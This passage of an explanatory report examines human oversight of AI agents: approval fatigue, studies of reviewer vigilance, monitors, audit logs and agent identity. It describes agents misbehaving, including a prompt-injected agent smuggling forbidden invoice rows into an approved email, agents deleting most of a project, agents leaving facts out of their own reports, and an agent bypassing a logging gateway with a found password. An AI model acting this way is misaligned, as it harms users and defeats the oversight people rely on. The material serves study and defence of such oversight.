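Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

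Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies therefore have a legal description of oversight but no complete set of European standards for putting it into practice.

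Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the provider of a system and the organisation that deploys it. The provider has to make it possible for the reviewer to be aware of the bias, but the reviewer usually works for the deployer, which decides how many requests she handles and how much time she gets. Awareness may not be enough to overcome the bias.

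### Estimating what gets through

The number of harmful actions that go ahead depends on both the approval rule and the reviewer. In an example with invented numbers, a company's agents take N = 2,000 actions a day, and a share p = 0.001 of them, or two a day, are harmful. Under the rule, a person reviews a share g = 0.9 of the harmful actions (the coverage) and refuses a share d = 0.7 of those she reviews (her detection rate).

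The approval step stops a harmful action only if the rule catches it and the person then refuses it, so it stops a share gd. The expected number missed is:

Np(1 − gd) = 2,000 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.74 a day

That is about five a week. Of the 0.74, 0.2 never reached the reviewer and she approved the other 0.54. If 10% of all actions need approval and each request takes her 20 seconds, she spends about 67 minutes a day answering 200 requests.

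Asking about every action would raise g to 1 and reduce the expected misses to 0.60 a day. Review would then take more than 11 hours. The gain also assumes that she stays as careful with 2,000 requests as with 200. If her detection rate fell below 63%, the company would miss more harmful actions than before, despite ten times the work. (Whether people do become less careful as approvals repeat is a separate empirical question.)

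The example also shows a problem with measuring oversight from approvals alone. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an action, because a low rate may mean that they approve everything automatically. Here only about one request in 111 is harmful, so a perfect reviewer would refuse fewer than 1% of requests, and a reviewer who approved everything would refuse none. Over a few days the two would be hard to tell apart, unless the company planted some bad requests as a test. IMDA also suggests tracking response times, because a very short one may be a warning sign, but a slow response doesn't prove that anyone read the request.

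The formula treats all harmful actions as equally bad, although wrongly deleting a backup can do far more damage than wrongly deleting a customer record. It also leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly refused 5% of acceptable requests, she would block about ten a day, compared with 1.26 harmful ones.

### How closely developers look

Developers say they often approve agents' actions without much scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who use coding agents, recruited through social media, referrals and the survey platform Prolific in August and September 2026. The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions after quality checks, and removed 251 of the others because they were completed too fast. About 64% of the respondents who gave a country lived in the United States, and half of the sample used agents daily.

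The survey asked how often respondents approved seven types of action without close review. 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

Wu and colleagues found little sign that developers who check an agent's code carefully also check its actions carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two tasks are separate because an action can do harm that never shows up in the code. For example, an agent can read a password file and then write a good program.

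Developers who inspected diffs, which show a file's changes line by line, less often approved four of the seven types of action without careful review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Inspecting diffs may make developers more careful about approvals, or cautious developers may do both.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. It does not show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, because developers who know more about the risks may also be more willing to admit to shortcuts. Still, it suggests that raising awareness alone may not lead developers to review more closely.

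In 48 of the 77 combinations tested, developers who gave their agents more autonomy in a given kind of work also tended to approve the agents' remaining requests with less scrutiny.

The survey also suggests that approval rules miss some of what worries developers most. Their most common reason for stepping in, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. IMDA's triggers mostly concern the kind of action, but an agent can misunderstand a task without doing anything that looks risky. When instructions were ambiguous, 57% of developers wanted agents to stop and ask. In the mail-order company, it would be more useful for the agent to ask what "outdated" means than to ask for approval of 40 deletions.

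All of these figures are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general. Approving a request without close review is not necessarily a mistake, since many requests are harmless. To measure how often approvals are mistaken, researchers need cases where the outcome is known.

### Approvals in reports of damaged files

The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed provide such cases, although only of things going wrong. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub, where developers report software problems, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. They concern 13 products, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). In 158 reports someone had suffered confirmed harm, another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing damage. The researchers sorted 100 reports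 by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

User review was a contributing cause in 105 reports, or 36%. In 80 of them, users had let actions through automatically, for instance by switching on "YOLO mode", which runs everything without asking. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to make a proper decision. Some reports had both problems. Reports could also have other causes, and the model's own errors contributed to 168 reports.

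When a user turns off approval requests, the approval step covers none of the agent's actions, so her detection rate no longer matters. According to Zhong and colleagues, users accept this because they could otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. In one report, a Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

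An uninformative request lowers the detection rate because the user looks at it but can't see the harm. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. Another request came from Codex after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The request showed a chain of shell commands that checked for the file, made the change and searched for the result. One option was to approve it and never be asked about `sed -i` again. Since `sed -i` edits files directly, a user who chose this option to save time would also have allowed many other edits.

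These reports cannot show how often approval fails. People rarely file a report when they refuse a bad command and nothing happens, so the successes are missing. The 36% is a share of the reported problems, and the share of approvals that end badly could be far smaller.

Zhong and colleagues propose asking users for permission less often and letting them review an agent's changes before they become permanent. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes to files in a separate layer until the user accepts or discards them. It asks beforehand only about sensitive access, such as reading a password file, because reading a secret can't be undone. In eight of 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task and stayed in the layer for the user to judge. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time,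 the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed less input from users.

This replaces many small decisions with one larger review at the end, which helps only if users notice the problems during that review. It also works only for files, because an email held in a layer until the review can't reach the customer on time.

### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

Some harmful results come from a series of actions that each look acceptable. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent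 may send email, and the file name is ordinary, but the email would send the invoice rows that the user wanted to keep back.

A reviewer who sees only that request can't tell whether the email is allowed, however carefully she reads it. If report.csv really did contain only totals, the agent would make the same request, word for word. She would have to either approve both requests, allowing a forbidden email, or reject both, blocking a legitimate one. A software rule that looks at one action at a time has the same limitation. Opening the file would settle this case, but not one where the file contains a single figure calculated from data the agent should not have used.

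A person asked to approve an agent's action on a file needs to know where the file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records this from the agent's tool calls, not from the agent's own account. Whenever the agent creates a file, the monitor assumes the file may contain material from everything the agent used to make it. If report.csv came from invoice rows, the monitor keeps that link even after someone renames or copies the file. Before an important action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's original instructions and classifies it as allowed, forbidden or, when part of the history is missing, unknown.

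The monitor's findings go into a new kind of approval request. It contains the user's instruction, the exact action, and a plain description of the combined effect: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and the email would send it to the auditor. The reviewer decides whether this is a violation and can open the records behind each claim.

To test it, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and split them into four groups of 20, each of which saw a different display. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests, for a total of 960. The last two columns of the table apply each group's results to the invented example of 2,000 actions a day.

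| Display | Harmful requests approved | Acceptable requests refused | Median time | Missed per day (example) | Review per day (example) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 1.19 | 54 min |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 0.98 | 78 min |
| Details, original instruction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 0.79 | 129 min |
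| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 0.64 | 111 min |

(The example uses the median as if it were the average, and real reviewers would see far fewer harmful requests than these volunteers did.)

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. They approved more than half of the harmful requests when they saw only a short description. When they saw the instruction and the full log, they approved about a third but took more than twice as long. This complicates IMDA's advice to keep requests short, because a short request saves time but must still include the facts people need to decide.

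Comparing the last two rows shows the effect of the new request, because both groups had the same facts. People who saw the consequence approved 29 of 120 harmful requests, while those with the log approved 39 of 120. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the new request reduced the approval rate for harmful requests by 7.9 percentage points. The plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the new request may have made no difference to that rate. People decided about five seconds faster with the new request, but they also refused slightly more acceptable requests, 17 compared with 15.

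The results by type of violation matter most for the invoice problem. The groups in this table overlap.

| Type of violation | Approved with the log | Approved with the consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the request itself | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Visible only from earlier steps | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Any violation in a 12-step task | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Dependent on a link across several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

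With the new design, approvals fell by about nine percentage points for violations visible only from earlier steps and by 7.5 points for violations visible in the request itself. If the design worked mainly by connecting earlier steps, the first drop should have been clearly larger than the second, so the new screen may just be easier to read. There was no improvement where the harm depended on a link across several steps. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a diagram might do better. Even this result is uncertain, because there were only 30 decisions per display.

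The volunteers were also given correct statements of the consequences. In practice the monitor has to work out the consequence first, which Hossain and colleagues tested separately. Out of 120 harmful actions, the monitor caught 107, missed seven and classified six as unknown. It caught 95% of violations visible in the action itself and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps. When the researchers removed its record of how files were connected, it caught 60% of the second kind.

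The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small AI models, blocking reduced harmful outcomes from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one model, and from 58 to 7 on the other. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Blocking prevented nearly nine in ten harmful outcomes, while volunteers with the best display refused about three in four harmful requests, but the comparison is rough because the tests used different cases. It suggests that software should handle clear violations if the user has stated a rule it can check.

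Hossain and colleagues would then send people the cases that the monitor classifies as unknown, which can be common. When the monitor received only part of the record and blocked every unknown case, agents completed 76.7% of their legitimate tasks. Human review might allow agents to complete more of them, but the researchers have not tested this, and the reviewer would also lack the evidence missing from the monitor's record.

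## Whether scrutiny declines as approvals repeat

The volunteers who judged the invoice emails made 12 decisions each, and half of the requests they saw were harmful. A developer who works with an agent all day may answer hundreds of requests, nearly all of them harmless. Approval fatigue could make that developer much less careful than the volunteers.

### Why repetition might weaken review

The reviewer in the earlier numerical example answers 200 requests a day, and about one in 111 is harmful. If she approves 100 of them without reading, there is a 40% chance that none was harmful. If any were, she may not find out for days, or at all. So from experience, reading the requests will seem to her like a waste of time.

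Reading approval requests carefully or refusing them slows the work immediately. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, quote Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for a person. A refusal may also leave the person unsure whether the agent has complied. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from Codex. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

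A tired reviewer may approve requests without reading them or turn them off, and both seem to be common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests bypassed.

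With so few harmful requests, the 97% alone is weak evidence of fatigue. A better test uses requests that researchers know to be harmful.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

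Fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment doesn't compare anyone's early performance with their own later performance. Testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been quick and careless from the start. Even early on, about five in six testers approved the command, so long sessions don't explain most of the failures. The testers may have cared less than they would about their own files. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change involving its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

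### The same reviewers over seven months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a slower change in records of ordinary work. They used reviews of pull requests that AI agents had submitted to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). From 2,494 human reviewers, they selected the 400 who had reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times. These 400 people wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

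The researchers put each person's reviews in chronological order, split them at the midpoint and compared the approval rates of the two halves. They also pooled all the reviews and sorted them into tenths by how much experience the reviewer had at the time of each review. The table compares the first and last tenths for every measure except the delay, for which it compares the two halves.

| Measure | Early reviews | Late reviews |
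|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Median delay from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, line comments fell by 22%, and the delay became about 3.5 times as long. The increase in approval was smaller when each reviewer was weighted equally, with the average rate rising from 30.5% in the first half to 36.6% in the second. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

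Most of the reviews contained only comments, with no approval or request for changes. The share of these comment-only reviews fell from about 61% to 52%, which accounts for roughly nine of the 14.5 points. Some reviewers may have started to approve in one step instead of commenting first and approving later. This would raise the approval rate per review even if reviewers approved no more code than before.

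Yu and colleagues then checked whether reviewers had become more lenient towards everyone. They collected 11,415 reviews of changes that people had written for the same projects, and 728 of the reviewers had also reviewed agents' changes. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes less often (30.7%) than human ones (37.8%). By June they approved agents' changes about ten points more often, while the rate for human changes had fallen to 29.1%. These are monthly rates for groups of reviewers, because only 26 individuals had reviewed enough of agents' work in both periods for a paired test.

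Pull request size does not explain the trend either, since the median stayed flat. The increase was clearest for GitHub Copilot, at 9.1 points. For the other three agents with enough data, the plausible ranges included zero.

### Fatigue, earned trust or better code

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers learned to trust the agents for good reasons, a growing backlog pushed them towards approval, or they got used to approving and stopped looking closely. They favour the last, mainly because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer line comments per review, while those whose rate hardly changed wrote about as many as before.

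But reviewers usually leave line comments to point out problems. If the code gets better, a careful reviewer finds fewer problems and approves more of it, so comments fall most where approvals rise most. Fatigue would produce the same correlation. The delay doesn't help much in telling the two explanations apart, because it includes the time a pull request waited before anyone opened it. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers waited longer and read for less time, but they had no record of reading time.

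The comparison with human-written code makes general leniency a less likely explanation. It can't rule out that the agents improved, which would also raise approval only for agents' code. All four main agents received updates during 2025. The researchers therefore modelled each person's approvals using both experience and calendar date. Experience predicted approval and the date hardly did, which counts against an improvement that reached everyone at once. However, the two are hard to separate because they rise together for any one person, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer. Reviewers who also assign the agent's tasks may learn to give better instructions, which would improve the code as they gain experience.

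Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more and commented less, but they had no direct measure of missed defects, so their results don't show whether more bad code got through. They acknowledge that they couldn't measure the quality of the agents' code over time, and that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to use AI to double their output of pull requests. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. But the rates of later reversals and follow-up fixes, which are a rough measure of the problems that reviewers missed, stayed flat.

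This is some evidence that lighter human review did little damage there. The evidence is incomplete because a defect leads to a reversal only if someone notices it, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. Within months of the order, automated reviewers were also covering more pull requests than people were, so they may have caught defects that people missed.

A falling comment rate can also mislead when the amount of code is growing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people wrote fewer review comments per thousand lines in open-source AI research projects, and took this as a sign of reduced attention. Over the same period, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. If a contributor's output grew by that much and reviewers wrote as many comments as before, the rate per line would fall by nearly two thirds.

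### What experienced users do

People can also oversee an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

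Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the work and intervening when needed. That is plausible, since users who had stopped paying attention would probably not interrupt more. But part of the increase in interruptions may simply result from switching approval off, because users can then no longer stop the agent by refusing a step and have to interrupt it instead.

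Many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's default settings steered new users towards approval.

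The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the figures in February had averaged about five a day.

Data from Anthropic's own staff provide some evidence that their trust in Claude Code was earned. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, though, and the figures don't measure whether staff missed harmful actions.

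Developers describe both trust and fatigue when researchers ask them. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time.
- 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges.
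- 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable.
- 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

Developers seem to ration their attention, and many keep some for risky actions. This works when the request shows the risk, but often it doesn't. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another said they had three hours to deliver something and read none of it.

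Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Software that learns to stop asking about whatever a user keeps approving could turn a tired user's habit into a permanent rule. Their data are self-reports from volunteers, and people who have stopped reading closely may not realise how much they miss.

### Whether long use wears away skill

Tiredness can pass after a night's sleep, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged use of agents also gradually weakens people's ability to judge the work, because they stop practising the skills it requires. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case that needs a person. After a year of automated clean-ups, the mail-order manager may have forgotten which kinds of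 account usually carry a guarantee, and could approve the wrong deletion even when fully alert.

Studies of people who use AI and other automation report weaker analytical thinking and less vigilance. Initial research on essay writing found lower brain connectivity among people who used a language model. The evidence on coding agents is mainly interviews and developers' own accounts. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues assumed an agent would follow its plan, and some felt distant from the code they had to review. None of this research measures whether people who oversee agents catch fewer errors after a year than at the start.

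Mitchell and colleagues also argue that training could create a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and a tired person may approve anything that reads smoothly. If a developer counts those approvals as successes, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, making errors even harder for reviewers to spot. Mitchell and colleagues support this argument with research on chatbots that flatter their users, but they don't test it on agents.

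Mitchell and colleagues' proposals could be useful even if the skill loss is small. A reviewer might record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. Organisations could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have them regularly do the task without AI. Which of these helps depends on the cause, since a break may restore attention but won't teach the manager about guarantees. Mitchell and colleagues admit that users may dislike systems that curb their reliance on AI, and that tracking reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance.

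They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say a search engine returns a page for users to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise one step of a plan already under way. This explains why adapting may be harder, but doesn't show whether people will manage it.

### Whether fewer requests would help

Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It thinks regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. Later figures from Anthropic give this view some support. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently engage more with plans. The 39% isn't a detection rate, however, since users may reject a safe plan simply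 because they want something else.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that designers should save people's attention for decisions that need judgement, but they are more worried about what happens between those decisions. They expect many users to lose track of what the agent is doing, whereas Anthropic describes an experienced user who watches the work and steps in.

Asking people for approval less often doesn't by itself make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant as it took 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.

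| Who decided | Requests per person | Oversteps blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model, which passed doubtful actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules the user had set: "allow", "ask" or "never" | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people with rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the oversteps they were asked about. Those who decided on every action approved 40% of oversteps. The two groups are hard to compare because the people with rules saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about, and Yan recruited some of these people later without random assignment. The session also took only about 11 minutes, so it can't show how fewer requests would affect someone who has been answering them for months.

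Choosing better which actions need approval may matter more than reducing the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies risk-adaptive screening, which varies the checks with the risk of an action, as the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security. The survey found no product that used it.

Claude Code's auto mode, the default on several plans since August 2026, uses an AI classifier to check riskier actions and block those it considers dangerous. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over approval. In tests described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. Anthropic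 advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems. Users of auto mode see far fewer routine approval requests, which should reduce fatigue, but Anthropic hasn't reported how well they judge the cases that still reach them.

### Planting errors over several months

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in reviewers' ordinary work, as do Pistillo and colleagues. US airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator already knows. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind for the people who review what AI monitors flag.

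An experiment to separate fatigue from earned trust could run for six months:

1. Reviewers agree to take part. They know that some requests will be fake, but not how many or when.
2. Researchers prepare harmful requests of varying difficulty and draw from the same pool throughout, so that the later ones are no easier than the early ones.
3. Software inserts these among real requests at random times. Approving one has no effect, and reviewers get no feedback until the end, because feedback would train them.
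4. Independent experts check a random sample of the real requests, to find out whether the agent itself is improving.
5. Partway through, some reviewers, chosen at random, take a week off from reviewing. Others start receiving requests from an unfamiliar agent, in the same format as before.

If approvals rise while reviewers keep catching planted errors at the same rate, the agent has probably improved and the reviewers are just as careful as before. If the detection rate falls, reviewers have become less careful, but the fall alone doesn't show why, because people also check an agent less when they have good reasons to trust it. The changes in step 5 help distinguish these explanations.

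| Cause of the decline | Detection after a week off | Detection with an unfamiliar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Recovers | Stays low |
| Earned trust | Stays low | Recovers |
| Lost skill | Stays low | Stays low |

The experts' sample would then show whether the trust was deserved. Real results would fit the table less neatly, because a reviewer can be both tired and trusting.

Researchers would need a manageable number of planted errors. If every decision were independent, they would need about 360 in each period they compare to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in the share of errors caught. With 40 reviewers, that is nine each in the first month and nine in the last. Researchers would need more in practice, because one person's decisions resemble each other. A reviewer with 200 requests a day sees about 4,000 a month, 36 of them harmful in the earlier example.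 Adding nine planted errors would raise the harmful share from 0.9% to 1.1%, probably too little to change what she expects.

As Pistillo and colleagues point out, such tests probably overstate detection in ordinary work, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The change in detection rates over six months should be more reliable than the rates themselves, if reviewers are about as aware of the test at the end as at the start.

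## Recording what an agent did

Anyone checking an agent's action after it has run depends on the records it left. An action log is a system's record of actions, kept for later inspection and ideally impossible for the agent to alter. The log's value depends on what each entry contains, which part of the system wrote it, and whether anyone could have changed it since.

### What an entry should contain

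Suppose the mail-order company's log contains the line "09:14:07 user=manager deleted 40 records". A week later, a customer complains that the company has no trace of his guarantee. From that line, an investigator can't tell whether the manager or the agent deleted the records, which 40 they were, or whether anyone approved the deletion. A more useful entry would have these parts:

| Part | Example | What it helps to establish |
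|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 09:14:07 UTC | The order of events, and which backup still has the records |
| Agent identity | Clean-up agent, version 2.1, run 318 | Which agent acted, and whether an update came shortly before the error |
| Delegated authority | The manager, who started the run at 09:10 | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Action and parameters | Delete, with all 40 customer numbers | Exactly what the agent tried to do |
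| Permission relied on | Rule 7: may delete inactive customers after approval | Whether the action was allowed, and which rule to change if it shouldn't have been |
| Approval | The manager allowed it at 09:13:52, after seeing 40 names | Who decided, and what she knew |
| Result | The database confirmed 40 deletions | Whether the action took effect |

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for such entries. It is an individual proposal, posted as a draft with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Every entry must have 12 fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, and the action's type, details and outcome. No required or optional field identifies the person who delegated the task. A person appears in the log if the agent refers a decision to her or if she overrides an action. Companies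 can add their own fields, but their logs may then record responsibility differently.

The draft also has a field for whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. An entry written afterwards can't show that anything checked the agent's permission first. For high-risk systems, Sharif requires an entry with the authorisation decision before any action that changes something outside the agent, and expects another with the result. If the log has the authorisation for the deletion but not its result after a crash, the investigator knows to check the database.

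### Who writes the record

The agent, the software that runs it, and the operating system or network can each produce a record of the same action. Suppose the clean-up agent writes a short script and runs it with the command `python3 cleanup.py`. The script deletes 40 customer records and mistakenly overwrites a spreadsheet of guarantees.

| Source of the record | What it would probably contain | What it can miss |
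|---|---|---|
| The agent | "Removed 40 outdated records", perhaps with a reason | Anything the model omits or gets wrong, such as the spreadsheet |
| The software that runs the agent | The exact command, the time, any approval and the text that came back | What the script did after it started, unless the script printed it |
| The operating system or network | The script wrote to the spreadsheet file and connected to the database | The purpose of the action, who asked for it, and usually the contents of encrypted connections |

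The agent's own account is the least reliable, because agents in tests often left out facts that a supervisor needed. Sharif accepts it only at the two lowest of the draft's five "trust levels", which depend on how well others can verify the agent's identity. Above those levels, the draft recommends a separate recorder, such as a gateway that writes an entry before it passes on the agent's request. Sharif argues that such a recorder has "no incentive to omit or alter records". That may be true of the software, but the company that runs it could have a strong incentive to do so if the log shows its agent harmed a customer.

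A gateway also records only the requests that pass through it. If the agent finds an old database password in a settings file and connects directly, the connection would appear in the database's own log but not in the gateway's.

Operating-system records are harder for an agent to avoid but also harder to read. A computer may open dozens of files just to start a Python script, so the one line about the spreadsheet is easy to overlook. It makes sense to keep all three kinds of record and investigate discrepancies, such as when the agent reports 40 deletions and the operating system shows a changed spreadsheet.

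### Whose name goes in the log

Even a detailed log can record the wrong actor. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes several ways this happens. People let agents log in with their personal passwords, so the database records the agent's actions under the person's name. Developers run agents on their laptops under their own user accounts, so the operating system also records the agent's actions as the developer's. Others give an agent a long-lived API key, a fixed string of characters that gives anyone who holds it access to a service. The log then shows which key was used but not who used it.

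NIST's remedy is to give each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting limited access, already supports much of this. In the mail-order company, it might work as follows:

1. The manager signs in to the company's identity system and starts the clean-up agent.
2. The identity system issues a token, a digital pass that names both the agent and the manager. The token allows lookups and deletions in the customer database and expires after an hour.
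3. The agent's software sends the token with each command.
4. The database checks the token, runs the command if the token allows it, and records both names.

The agent never needs the manager's password, and the log records what she did separately from what the agent did for her. Two industry coalitions asked NIST for durable logs that clearly separate human intent from agent execution in this way, according to Kotz in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

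When the clean-up agent passes part of the job to another agent, that agent should get a narrower token that still names the manager, or the link to her is lost. NIST mentions work on specifications for this, including one called Transaction Tokens.

Even a correct name is limited evidence of responsibility. The manager's name in the approval field shows only that someone using her account clicked a button at 09:13:52. She may not have read the 40 names, given approval fatigue, which NIST also warns about.

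### NIST's identity project

The blog post draws on responses to a concept paper from February 2026. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, outlined a possible project for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. The project would cover five areas:

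- **Identification:** telling agents apart from people, and managing what each agent may do
- **Authorisation:** granting rights to agents and enforcing them
- **Delegation:** linking an agent to the user it acts for
- **Logging:** linking each action to the agent that took it, and making actions and results visible
- **Data flows:** tracking where an agent's instructions and data came from

Much of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how to tie an agent's identity to a person's when that person has to approve an action, and how to give an agent as few rights as possible when nobody can fully predict what it will need. They also ask how agents can log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Intent is the hardest part, because a record of the reason an agent gave doesn't show that it was the real reason.

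The project concentrates on agents inside an organisation, which can control both the agents and the systems they use. Its first phase would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources. It could help the mail-order company identify its own clean-up agent, but not determine whether a customer placing an order is a person or an agent using that person's password.

The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk on 10 November. Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, was to explain how the responses had shaped the project, which the listing still described as "planned". The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously. In mid-November its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project description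 as a future step. (The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".) The NCCoE plans to eventually produce a guide with example systems that other organisations can copy, which will probably take some time.

### Logs spread over several services

One run can leave records in many places. The mail-order company's server has the log of the agent's commands, the database has its own log, and the model's provider may keep the text that the model received. If the agent emails the affected customers, the email service has a record too. Each service may use a different format, a different clock and a different name for the agent.

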